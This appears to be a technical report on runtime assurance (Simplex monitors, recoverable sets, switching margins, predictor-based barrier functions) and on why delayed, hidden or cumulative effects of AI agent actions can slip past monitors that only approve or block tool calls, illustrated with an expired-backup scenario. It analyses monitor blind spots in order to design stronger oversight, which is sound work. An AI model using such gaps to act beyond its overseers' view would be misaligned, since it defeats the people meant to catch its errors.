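# Delayed, Hidden and Cumulative Harms as a Limit on Runtime Assurance for AI Agents

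## How runtime assurance decides when to switch

Runtime assurance is an engineering method for running a controller that nobody has managed to verify, such as a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. A monitor watches the system while this controller runs it. When the system comes close to breaching a safety requirement, the monitor hands control to a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour that the designers trust, such as a verified controller, a halt or a restore procedure. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) list uses in cars, walking robots, air traffic control and spacecraft, and think the method is becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in autonomous systems.

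Runtime assurance is attractive for AI because its safety argument does not depend on how the controller works, so a more complex and less intelligible controller does not make the argument harder. The argument does depend on the monitor switching to the fallback while the fallback can still save the system. For an aircraft, that window is a matter of seconds and can be calculated from physics. An AI agent that sends messages, edits records or moves money can have effects that appear days later, that nobody observes, or that do harm only when they add up. Whether any monitor could switch in time in those cases depends on what information the switching rule needs.

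### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is called Simplex. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s for upgrading industrial control software, because new software may contain errors and operators would rather not stop production to find them. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) showed how to introduce new controllers while the system runs, and demonstrated this on a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) restated the idea more generally. Crenshaw's thesis (2008), written under Sha, describes Simplex as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

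In a typical design, the unverified controller proposes a command in each control cycle. The monitor reads the state of the system and works out whether the fallback could still take over after that command and keep everything within limits. If it could, the command passes unaltered. If not, the switching logic discards it and sends the machine the fallback's command instead. Some designs return control to the unverified controller as soon as the danger has passed. Others keep the fallback in charge until a separate condition holds, such as a reset by a human operator.

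The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on the F-16 fighter since autumn 2014, is one example. Hobbs and colleagues describe a save in May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

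The unverified controller in this case is a person, and the fallback is a single fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull at five times the force of gravity. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now, and switches when that path comes within a buffer of the terrain on a stored map. The monitor therefore doesn't need to predict what the pilot will do in the next minute.

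### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

Three nested sets of states make the rule exact.

- The *safe set* contains every state that currently breaks no safety requirement.
- The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the given fallback can keep the system in the safe set from then on.
- The *trigger set* is smaller still, and the monitor stays quiet while the system is inside it. Leaving it causes the switch.

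The trigger set lies inside the recoverable set, which lies inside the safe set. (The literature does not agree on names. Hobbs and colleagues call the first of these the constraint set and keep the word "safe" for the second, while Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, speak of admissible and recoverable states.)

A state can meet every safety requirement now even though a violation has become unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, so it breaks no requirement, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

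In the simplest case, a vehicle can brake at one unit of speed per second, so it needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop from speed *v*. At distance *d* from the wall, it is recoverable only if *v*² ≤ 2*d*. At a distance of 8 units, a speed of 4 is just recoverable, but a speed of 5 is not, because stopping would take 12.5 units. A vehicle that goes from the first state to the second leaves the recoverable set, and the moment it does so can be called the loss point. Nothing visible happens at that moment, so an alarm that detects only broken limits will not sound until the collision.

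A monitor cannot simply check whether the next state is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that, because of inertia, it may be too late for any correction by the time the next state is unsafe.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback. A car at a given position and speed can be recoverable with one fallback but not with another. Better brakes enlarge the recoverable set, and a fallback that swerves might too. The set can grow only as far as what control theorists call the viability kernel, which is the largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve within the machine's physical limits.

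A designer can calculate the recoverable set in advance, as with the formula for the braking vehicle, but for systems with many variables the calculation quickly becomes intractable or yields only a small and cautious part of the true set. The other way is to simulate the fallback while the system runs. Starting from the present state, or the state that the proposed command would lead to, the monitor runs a model forward with the fallback in control. It checks that the path stays in the safe set for the length of the simulation and ends in a state where the system can safely remain for good. Examples of such states are a parked car, an aircraft circling at a safe height, and a spacecraft in an orbit that never comes near its neighbour.

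The end condition matters because a simulation covers only ten or sixty seconds, while the definition of recoverability covers all future time. The simulation can show that a state is recoverable only if it ends where the system is known to stay safe. Running a longer simulation is not an easy substitute, since Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer.

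The black-box design of 2021 takes the simulation approach furthest, because its fallback controller needs no verification either. That controller only suggests sequences of commands, and the monitor accepts a sequence after checking that it keeps the system safe permanently. If the next suggestion fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last sequence that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that this is safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that the system starts with one safe sequence stored and that the checks are correct. Safety therefore depends on the check and on the model of the system that it uses.

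### The margin

A perfect monitor with no delay could wait until the system reached the edge of the recoverable set. Real monitors take readings at intervals, spend time computing, and send commands that take time to arrive. The unverified controller remains in charge throughout, and it may be heading straight for the edge. The usual remedy is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin:

*switching margin = greatest rate of change × total reaction time*

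The reaction time is the worst-case time between the system leaving the trigger set and the fallback taking over. It excludes what the fallback then needs to do its work, which the recoverable set already accounts for.

Suppose a tank can hold 100 units of liquid and must not overflow. The level rises at up to 1.5 units a second. The fallback is to close the inlet valve, which takes 3 seconds. In the worst case, liquid enters at the full rate until the valve has shut, adding 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 units, so the valve must start to close by level 95.5. Between 95.5 and 100, with the valve fully open and the inflow at its greatest, the tank is still safe but already lost, because closing the valve can no longer prevent an overflow.

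The monitor adds a delay of 2 seconds: one second between readings, half a second for a reading to arrive and half a second for the command to reach the valve. The level can rise by another 3 units in that time, so the trigger must be set at 92.5 or lower.

| Set | Level, valve open | What fixes the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | up to 100 | the size of the tank |
| Recoverable | up to 95.5 | 3 seconds of closing at 1.5 units a second |
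| Trigger | up to 92.5 | 2 seconds of reaction at 1.5 units a second |

Suppose an engineer sets the trigger at 94 instead. In the worst case, the level passes 94 just after a reading. One second later it passes the loss point, 95.5, before the monitor has issued a command. The valve begins to close at 97 and finishes when 101.5 units have come in. The overflow starts three seconds after the loss point, and every reading in between is within the limit.

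Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, put this reasoning into a machine-checked proof at NASA. They assume a monitor that samples at least once in every interval of a fixed length. The proof depends on three requirements. First, the system must start safe, with either the monitor's condition or a "handover condition" true. Second, if the monitor's condition fails and the unverified controller keeps running for up to one interval, the system must still be safe and satisfy the handover condition. Third, from any state that satisfies the handover condition, the fallback must keep the system safe for as long as the fallback runs.

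Slagel and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that has to stop short of a wall. They treat the controller as a black box and assume only that it never accelerates the vehicle harder than the brakes can slow it. The handover condition requires that the vehicle has used at most half of its permitted distance and is moving slowly enough for the brakes to stop it within the other half. They report that attempting a proof showed them how often the monitor had to sample. They conclude more generally that a designer must account for the drift between samples.

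Using a single worst-case rate for every situation can trigger the switch earlier than necessary. If the tank is filling at only 0.5 units a second, a switch at 92.5 leaves the level at 95, five units below the brim. The distributed design of 2020 instead recomputes the margin from the current state. It uses a function that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge, and switches when the function's value is smaller than the largest drop possible in one control period. Control returns only when the value exceeds several times that drop, which prevents rapid switching back and forth between controllers. With a factor of three, this rule would close the tank's valve at 92.5 and hand back control once outflow had brought the level below 86.5.

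Larger safety margins cause more unnecessary interventions, which limits how large they can be in practice. The developers of the F-16 system ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere", "prevent collisions". Collision prevention could come last because the pilot can turn the system off, and one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. To find out how late the system could wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From this they derived a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that begins with less time than that to spare comes later than an alert pilot would have acted, so it does not count as a nuisance. For the F-16, this leaves a narrow window in which a recovery is late enough for the pilot to tolerate and early enough to save the aircraft.

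### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers any controller, however bad. In return it makes four assumptions about everything else.

1. **The designer knows the recoverable set**, or at least a part of it that is certain to lie inside. This takes an accurate model of the system and a fallback that works as described. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, state the trade-off for their own robot controllers: an estimate that is too large is unsafe, and one that is too small makes the monitor switch before it has to. The set can also change under the designer's feet. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, point out that a physical failure can alter how the system behaves, after which the original Simplex design may no longer work. If the tank's valve sticks and needs 5 seconds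 to close, recovery has to begin by 92.5, and the old trigger leaves no margin at all.

2. **The monitor can tell whether the current state is inside the set.** The level gauge has to be working, and accurate to within whatever allowance the margin makes for error. Designers of the F-16 system added integrity checks for this reason, since with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. What a monitor must be able to observe is a large question of its own.

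3. **The state contains everything that decides the future**, apart from disturbances whose size the designer has bounded. For the tank, the level alone is not enough. At level 98 with the valve wide open the tank is lost. At level 98 with the valve two seconds into closing, at most 1.5 units more can enter, and it is fine. The state has to include the valve's position, and if a long pipe joined valve and tank it would have to include the liquid in the pipe. Hobbs and colleagues concede that in practice one rarely gets the whole state into a single list of variables, even for aircraft.

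4. **The reaction time has an upper bound.** An average will not do. Jäger and colleagues measured the decision module on a path-following robot at 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, a gap of almost 150 times. Both figures fit comfortably within the robot's control period. The margin has to cover the larger one.

These assumptions are ordinary for a machine that obeys known physics, since engineers can test a valve, calibrate a gauge and time a processor. A larger margin can compensate for a slow monitor or a noisy gauge. It can't compensate for a variable that the designer left out of the state, because the distance to the edge of the safe region is then measured without that variable.

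### When the controller is a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, query a database, send an email or place an order. The parts of Simplex seem to have counterparts in such an agent. The model is the unverified controller, a filter on its tool calls is the monitor, and the fallback is whatever happens when the filter rejects a call.

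The comparison with the tank starts to weaken when we consider the state. For an AI agent, the state is the outside world, not the agent or the record of its calls. It includes the messages in other people's inboxes, the copies that other programs have made of a record, the money that has left an account, and what a customer now believes about a refund. The monitor has access only to the proposed call, the session history and whatever the tools return, so it cannot measure the rest. There is also no obvious maximum rate of change unless somebody builds in a limit. The tank's inlet admits at most 1.5 units a second, whereas a deletion command may remove one file or a whole archive and take about as long to issue in either case.

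An agent's fallback is often just to stop, which is reasonable if the stopped state is itself safe. The black-box paper makes the same point about vehicles. A car can pull over and a drone can go to an emergency landing site, but a group of fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying in circles that do not cross until people can intervene. Even a good fallback can be wrong at certain moments. The F-16 system, for example, must not start its manoeuvre during aerial refuelling. Stopping is safe for an agent that edits files in an isolated copy of a project, provided nothing leaves that copy, because the unfinished work can be cleaned up later. But an agent halted halfway through moving customer records between two systems may leave some of them in neither, and halting an agent does not recall an email it has already sent.

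When the fallback is "stop", the recoverable set consists of the states from which no requirement will ever be broken if the agent does nothing more. Whether the current state is in this set depends on which processes the agent has already started.

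## The action, the loss of recoverability, the first evidence and the harm

To tell whether a monitor could have stepped in before a process that the agent started did damage, it helps to separate five moments:

- The *action* is the step that sets the effect going, such as a tool call that changes a database.
- The *loss point*, as before, is the moment at which the system leaves the recoverable set.
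- The *first evidence* is the earliest observation within the monitor's reach that distinguishes the harmful course of events from a harmless one.
- The *alarm* is the monitor's decision to switch.
- The *harm* is the first breach of a safety requirement.

One tank's engineer set the trigger too high, at 94. The alarm came 2.5 seconds before the overflow, which was too late because the command and the valve together needed 3.5 seconds.

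So a warning that precedes the harm can still be useless. It has to leave the fallback enough time to finish:

*first warning + alarm delay + fallback's working time ≤ deadline*

The first warning is the first evidence or a valid forecast, whichever comes earlier. The alarm delay is the time from that warning until the fallback takes over. The deadline is the latest moment at which the fallback can finish its work. The loss point is the deadline minus the time the fallback needs to do its work, so the condition is that the fallback takes over no later than the loss point.

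*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds this condition into a programming framework for robots. The monitor runs at a fixed interval. At each check it calculates every state the robot could reach within the next two intervals, whatever the unverified controller does, and it switches to the fallback if any of those states lies outside the safe set. Looking only one interval ahead would not be enough, because by the next check the robot might already be at the edge of the set, with no time for the fallback to run even once. The fallback must be able to keep the robot inside SOTER's "safe set" indefinitely, so that set corresponds to what this report calls the recoverable set.

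A forecast of this kind counts as a warning even though nothing has gone wrong yet. It is valid only if, as Desai and colleagues assume, the monitor's readings contain enough information for the calculation and the designer knows every command the controller could issue.

Intervention on an AI agent can come too late because the evidence appears late or because it leaves too little time to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported failures of chatbots and agents into categories that include both problems. In 152 of the reports, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but left no meaningful opportunity to stop it. Because these counts cover only publicly reported failures, they do not show how often either problem occurs.

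### Delayed, latent and cumulative effects

A *delayed effect* is a consequence that arrives some time after the action that caused it. The loss point may still come at the time of the action. Suppose an agent posts a thousand letters with the wrong price on Monday, and the first customer is misled on Thursday. The loss point is on Monday because the letters can't be retrieved once they are posted. Between Monday and Thursday, the letters are a *pending effect*, a consequence already in motion that will arrive even if the agent stops now. Delay alone need not defeat a monitor. Posted letters arrive in a few days, so a monitor that counts them as part of the state can forecast their effects, but to prevent the harm it has to do so before they are posted.

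A *latent effect* is a consequence that already exists but that no available observation shows. It delays the first evidence, possibly until after the loss point or even after the harm. Whether an effect is latent depends on what the monitor can observe. For example, a wrong digit in a customer's price is latent if the monitor checks only whether the field contains a number, but not if it compares the number with the signed contract.

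*Cumulative harm* depends on the sum or combination of many actions, none of which is harmful alone, so no single action stands out as the one to stop. If a company can afford to give away 20,000 euros in discounts, an agent that grants 50 euros at a time exceeds that limit with its 401st discount. A monitor that judges each discount separately can't distinguish the 401st from the others, even if it has full and immediate evidence about every one.

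A single effect can be latent, delayed and cumulative. Slides from a conference talk published by USENIX (2021) describe a "slow bleed", in which one system stops updating its data or starts producing corrupted data, and other systems go on reading it. The fault is latent because it may go unnoticed for weeks or months. The harm is delayed because the losses come later than the fault, and cumulative because each day's loss is too small to detect but the total is large.

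### A backup that expires

The five moments can be far apart in time, as a hypothetical example shows. A company with 200,000 customers keeps a database of the price each customer negotiated. On day 0, an agent cleaning up the database mistakes a rare but valid price code for a typo and replaces it with the standard price. This changes 2,000 records, or 1%.

The company makes a backup every night and deletes it after 30 days, so the last backup from before the clean-up disappears on day 30. Loading a backup and copying the old prices across takes two days. On day 41 a customer sees the wrong price in her online account and complains. The company does not use the prices until day 60, when it sends out invoices, and the safety requirement is that every customer receives a correct invoice that day.

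| Day | What happens | What a monitor can observe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent overwrites 2,000 prices (action) | A permitted job that ends without errors |
| 28 | A restore can no longer finish in time if it starts later than this (loss point) | Nothing new |
| 30 | The company deletes the last clean backup | A routine deletion |
| 41 | A customer complains (first evidence and alarm) | The fault |
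| 60 | Wrong invoices go out, or none (harm) | The harm itself |

The warning comes on day 41 and the restore takes two days, so it would finish on day 43, 13 days after the day 30 deadline. The company learns of the fault 19 days before the harm and can still hold back the 2,000 invoices, but it has no backup from which to produce correct ones.

The agent does nothing on day 28, and the live database does not change. Only the age of a file in storage has changed since day 0. A safeguard that works by approving or refusing the agent's actions therefore has no action to refuse that day. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people are justified in relying on AI systems, points out that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and can base its decisions only on information that it observes. The agent does not control the storage system's scheduled deletion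 of old files, and no observation connects the deletion with the clean-up job a month earlier.

Halting the agent on day 1 would prevent a second bad clean-up, but it would not repair any prices or stop the clean backup from ageing. If halting is the only fallback, the system leaves the recoverable set on day 0, because from then on the invoices will be wrong even if the agent never acts again.

A careful audit on day 0 might not help either. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes checking that every change in the data matches an approved action in the log, and that every approved action matches a change in the data. He notes that wrong content written to an approved target passes this check, so all 2,000 overwritten prices would pass.

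The loss point depends on the age of the newest clean backup, which rises by one day each day and reaches the edge of the recoverable set at 28 days. Given that age, a simple program could predict the loss point four weeks ahead. But the monitor can read only the age of each backup and cannot tell which ones are clean. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the newest saved state from the newest state that the evidence supports reusing. On day 30 the company has thirty complete, readable backups, and all of them contain the wrong prices.

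The figures in this example are invented, but long detection delays do occur. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large online services, draws on a study of 19 data recovery efforts at the company. The most challenging involved low-grade corruption or deletion that engineers discovered weeks to months after the faulty software was released. Those faults came from ordinary software bugs, and the chapter does not say when the clean copies would have expired. It does show that a fault can stay hidden for longer than a month of backups would cover.

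### A backup job that breaks

Suppose the agent leaves the prices alone and instead breaks the nightly backup job, so that it still reports success but writes empty files. Every record in the live database is still correct. It is less obvious here whether the company has lost its ability to recover or only some redundancy.

Whether the system is still inside the recoverable set depends on what else can damage the data. If only the agent can, halting it keeps every price correct, and the system remains inside the set. But the company has lost redundancy, and its margin for recovery shrinks each day. After a bad write on day 5, the company could use an old backup to restore any price that had not changed since that backup was made. After day 30 no real backup remains, and a single bad write would take the system out of the recoverable set.

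If disks can also fail, halting the agent is not enough, because a disk failure can destroy the live data while the agent is off. A fallback must handle every disturbance the designer committed to covering, and a company that makes nightly backups has presumably committed to covering disk failure. If so, the company loses recoverability itself by day 30 at the latest, and sooner if prices have changed since the last good backup. This can happen even if every record is correct.

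A live duplicate of the database would help recovery only after a disk failure. Google warns that replication is not recoverability, because automatic synchronisation sends a mistaken deletion to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

From the first night, anyone who tries to restore a file can discover that the backup job is broken. The failure is latent only for a monitor that relies on the job's own status message. Completing a task also doesn't show that the protection was in place. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examines cases in which a protective operation fails, the agent changes its plan, and the task then succeeds without the protection.

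### Recoverable by what, at what cost and by when

As with the braking car, recoverability in these examples depends on the fallback. For the overwritten prices, halting the agent is already useless on day 0, while restoring the backup works if it starts by day 28. A fallback that suspends the deletion of old backups before restoring the prices could start almost as late as day 30.

Definitions of reversibility differ in what they require. The classical planning definition, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts it, requires only that some sequence of later actions can restore the initial state. Metere calls an effect reversible only if the agent's runtime holds a recent snapshot and can restore the earlier state without anyone else's help. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when the cost of compensation is prohibitive.

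Whether the overwritten prices are recoverable also depends on how much the company will spend to restore them. Suppose it has the signed contracts on paper, and looking up and retyping one price takes 15 minutes. Restoring all 2,000 prices would take 500 hours, which five people working full time could just finish between the complaint on day 41 and the invoices on day 60. If the company is willing to pay for this, the system is still recoverable on day 41, and the loss point comes after the complaint. A designer has to decide beforehand how much repair work the company will pay for, because otherwise "recoverable" could describe any state that somebody could repair with unlimited effort.

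Intact data can be effectively lost if it can't be recovered before a deadline. *Achieving Digital Permanence* (Blum and Beyer, 2018) gives the example of accounts stored on a tape that takes eight days to read, when an auditor wants them on Thursday. Google describes an email provider that told its users their messages were gone for good, then found a way to recover them several days later. By then the users had spent more than a week without their mail, and some had set up new email accounts elsewhere.

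Reversing a command can also leave its consequences in place. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration after an agent's tool call: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever restores it already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. On day 20 the company has the record and the authority. But if a customer has already seen the wrong price online and moved to a competitor, correcting her record will not bring her back.

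Restoring data can also cause new damage. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file reproduced the original exactly but erased what someone else had written since. A merge that compared the saved version with both later ones kept the other person's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Similarly, if the company simply reloaded the database from before day 0, it would delete every legitimate change made since then.

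Some consequences fall on people who have nothing to do with the agent or its user. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, an agent testing a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends that designers describe undo by its effect on consequences, since reverting a file on one machine does not retract a release that has already gone out. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that hardly any of the systems it covers can trace and reverse the decisions that followed from a bad record. Even fewer can reverse outside effects such as payments.

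*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, is more optimistic about local actions. It saves a snapshot before every action it classifies as destructive, including database writes, and concludes that no action within the system's own domain is truly irreversible. It concedes that sent emails and calls to outside services may be irreversible. A snapshot of the overwritten prices, however, would help only as long as the company kept it, and in the example the old prices were not kept long enough.

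### The argument against relying on switching

The case against runtime assurance for such actions can now be put in four premises.

1. Switching protects only if the fallback takes over while the system is inside the recoverable set.
2. The monitor acts on present observations and a bounded forecast.
3. Some agent actions lead out of the recoverable set before either of these gives warning.
4. No margin covers such actions, short of forbidding them.

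Switching therefore gives no guarantee for such actions, though an agent may take thousands of others for which switching works well.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since any state from which a fallback could reliably meet every requirement would be inside its recoverable set. A critic can still object to the standard, because switching late can reduce harm. Holding back the invoices on day 41 breaks the requirement, but it is worth doing because it spares 2,000 customers a wrong bill. Premise 1 is only that switching late cannot guarantee safety. To defeat the premise in a particular case, a critic has to find a different fallback that still works, and the paper contracts might be one.

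Premise 2 describes how monitors work. A monitor's present observations may include a stored history, but it cannot use evidence that does not exist yet. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) examines which rules a monitor can enforce on a program when it can block some actions and only observe others. The paper quotes an earlier example about email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the real reply to see whether the program misuses it, and then decide not to send the message, because the reply arrives only if the message was sent.

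A forecast with no time limit would refute this premise. Some systems allow one, such as a car whose simulation ends with it safely parked. Something similar may be possible for an agent confined to an isolated copy of a project. For an agent that writes to customers or shared databases, proving safety would require a model of what other people and programs will do with what they receive.

Premise 3 is only that such actions exist, so one realistic example supports it. The overwritten prices show that events can happen in this order, but finding out how often they do would require measured timings from real agents. To refute the premise for a particular deployment, the designer would have to show that, for every action available to the agent, a warning comes before the loss point, early enough for the alarm and the handover. This is easier when the agent has a narrow set of tools.

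The formula for the switching margin, rate of change times reaction time, shows why premise 4 is plausible. In the example, the age of the newest clean backup grows by one day each day, and 41 days pass before anybody reacts, so the margin would have to be 41 days. But the loss point comes only 28 days after the action, so the monitor would have to switch 13 days before the agent touched the data. Any trigger after the action would be too late, and the monitor could only refuse the action in advance. Since a harmful clean-up job and a harmless one look the same on day 0, it would have to refuse both.

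Premise 4 is weakest in its claim that an action can only be allowed or forbidden. The company could also keep its backups for longer or delay the agent's changes. Forty-three days of backups would have been just enough for a complaint on day 41. But to choose a long enough period in advance, someone has to know the longest time a fault can stay hidden.

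## Delays that are known: margins and prediction

The company with the overwritten prices could not choose a backup period because nobody knew how long a fault might stay hidden. Many delays are easier to handle because their length is known. Water takes a fixed time to run down a pipe, and a supplier may always deliver two weeks after an order. Runtime assurance can handle such delays, even long ones, as long as the monitor tracks what is already on its way.

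### A tank with a long pipe

Suppose engineers replace the tank's inlet valve with a gate at the far end of a pipe that water takes 60 seconds to flow through. Like the old valve, the gate admits at most 1.5 units a second and takes 3 seconds to close, and the monitor still needs 2 seconds to react. But any water in the pipe when the gate shuts will run into the tank.

A monitor that reads only the level has to assume that the pipe is full. After the level passes the trigger, water could keep arriving at the full rate for 2 + 3 + 60 = 65 seconds, which adds 97.5 units. The trigger would have to sit at 2.5 units out of 100, which would make the tank useless.

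Suppose the engineers add a flow meter at the gate, and the monitor stores its readings for the last 60 seconds. The gate has been open only a little, and the readings add up to 18 units. This water is a pending effect, since it will arrive whatever the monitor does. At most 7.5 more units can enter during the 5 seconds before the gate is shut. The monitor can wait until the level reaches 74.5, because 74.5 + 18 + 7.5 = 100.

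| Water in the pipe | Latest level at which to switch |
|---|---|
| none | 92.5 |
| 18 units | 74.5 |
| 90 units (a minute at full flow) | 2.5 |

In each row the two numbers add up to 92.5, which was the trigger for the tank without a pipe. Once the monitor counts the water in the pipe as if it were already in the tank, the margin has to cover only the 5 seconds in which more water can get past the gate, rather than the 60.

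The monitor needs the length of the pipe's delay, or at least an upper bound on it. If the engineers believe that water takes 40 seconds to arrive, the monitor adds up only the last 40 seconds of readings. At a steady flow, it counts 12 units instead of 18 and doesn't switch until the level reaches 80.5. In the worst case, 106 units end up in a tank that holds 100. Overestimating the delay is safer, because the monitor then counts some water twice, once in the pipe and once in the tank, and switches earlier than it has to.

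### Why the recent past belongs to the state

As with the closing valve, the level alone does not describe the system's state. With a long pipe, the monitor must also track the gate's settings over the past minute. *Control Barrier Functionals* (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways the past can matter. A command may take effect late, as with the gate, or how a system changes now may depend on where it was some time ago, as in metal cutting, where a tool runs over the marks it left one turn earlier. In the second case, the state is the system's whole path over the delay period, and a safe set becomes a set of such paths.

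A computer that acts at fixed intervals can store this past as a short list. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, represents goods in transit as the shipments of the last *L* periods, where *L* is the delivery time. In each period, the oldest shipment arrives and is removed from the list.

Sometimes a monitor needs only the total of what has arrived and what is still on its way. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulates human decisions in operations management, defines a firm's inventory position as the stock on hand plus the stock ordered but not yet received. The same sum for the tank is the water in it plus the water still in the pipe, and this is enough because nothing flows out. If a drain removed 0.3 units a second, 18 units arriving evenly over a minute would never raise the level, but 18 units arriving in the first 12 seconds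 would raise it by 14.4. The monitor would then need to know when each part of the water entered the pipe.

In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order beer from one another with delays of several weeks. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes how a small, temporary change in customer demand leads to large swings in orders further up the chain, and notes that many players fail to account for beer they have ordered but not yet received. When language models play, their decisions can differ between runs even if demand and stock are the same. A monitor therefore can't infer an agent's past orders from demand and stock. It has to record them, which is easy if they all pass through it.

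### Barrier functions and predicted states

Control theory has a general method for this, which combines a barrier function with a prediction. A *control barrier function*, *h*, is the kind of function that the distributed Simplex design of 2020 used to decide when to switch: positive inside the set to be protected, zero at its edge and negative outside. The barrier condition limits how fast *h* may fall:

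*h at the next step ≥ γ × h now, with γ between 0 and 1*

With γ = 0.9, the system may use up at most a tenth of its remaining room in each step. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves in one line that *h* then never becomes negative, because after *k* steps it is at least γ to the power *k* times its starting value. In continuous time, the condition lets *h* fall at a rate of at most α times *h*, for some constant α.

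A filter built on this condition picks the command that satisfies it and is closest to what the unverified controller proposed. It therefore changes the controller's command only as much as the condition requires, whereas Simplex would hand over to a fallback. The designer has to choose *h* so that an acceptable command always exists. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021) warn in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* that the existence of such a command is hard to verify when the commands have limits. For the car two feet from the wall, the distance to the wall would be a useless barrier function, because no braking command could keep it positive.

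When commands take effect late, checking the condition at the present state is no help, because a new command can't change anything until the delay has passed. *Predictor feedback* moves the check to the moment when the command will begin to act:

1. The filter reads the present state and looks up the commands that it has already sent but that have not yet taken effect.
2. It runs a model of the system forward over the delay, applying those stored commands in order. The result is the predicted state.
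3. It applies the barrier condition to the predicted state and chooses the new command accordingly.
4. It adds the new command to the store, drops the oldest one, and starts again.

For the tank, the predicted level is the present level plus the water in the pipe, and *h* can be 92.5 minus that sum. Suppose the filter acts once a second with γ = 0.9. If the level is 60 and the pipe holds 18 units, *h* is 14.5 and the filter lets in up to 1.45 units over the next second, which is almost the full flow. If the pipe holds 27.5 units instead, the gauge still reads 60, but *h* is only 5 and the filter lets in at most 0.5 units.

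Molnar and colleagues prove that the predicted state follows the same equations as a system without delay, so the guarantee for such systems also applies when there is a delay. The one extra condition is that the system must stay safe during the first delay period, when no new command can reach it.

The method does not require predicting what the unverified controller will do next, because the controller's past commands are on record and its future commands must pass the filter before they take effect. The safety argument therefore still holds for any controller.

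Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, apply the same idea to a design with a fallback. Their algorithm runs the model through the stored commands, then checks whether a backup controller could bring the system from the resulting state to a small region known to be safe. They tested this on a simulated Segway that had to stay within half a metre of a fixed point. An ordinary barrier condition kept it there at 40 updates a second, but failed when they added a delay of 30 milliseconds. Their more robust version kept the Segway within bounds. They argue that using the known delay reduces performance much less than making a controller safe for every delay in a range. In the tank example, using the known delay likewise gives a trigger of 74.5 instead of 2.5.

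### When the prediction is wrong

Predictions over longer delays usually have larger errors. Molnar and colleagues add that a system's surroundings are typically harder to predict than the system itself. They simulate an automated car that follows a human driver and responds to commands one second late. A filter that ignored the delay became unsafe even while the car in front kept a constant speed. A filter that predicted both cars' positions, assuming the front car's speed would stay constant, was safe until the human driver braked. A third filter allowed for braking of up to 2.5 metres per second squared and stayed safe throughout, but it kept the automated car a little further back than necessary.

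That allowance grows quickly with the delay. If the car in front can brake at up to 2.5 metres per second squared, after one second its speed can be off by 2.5 metres per second and its position by 1.25 metres. After ten seconds, the same formulas give 25 metres per second and 125 metres. The allowance for position grows with the square of the delay, so a bound that hardly affects the filter over one second can make it useless over ten.

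In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) also address safety requirements that may conflict. A car following another must keep its distance without braking harder than its brakes allow. There may be no command that does both, even when each requirement could be met alone. In their design, the controller sets how fast the acceleration command changes, so the filter can treat the limit on the command like any other safety requirement. They derive an exact formula for when both requirements can be met together. For a braking car, the extra braking needed to keep its distance must not exceed the extra braking still available within the limit.

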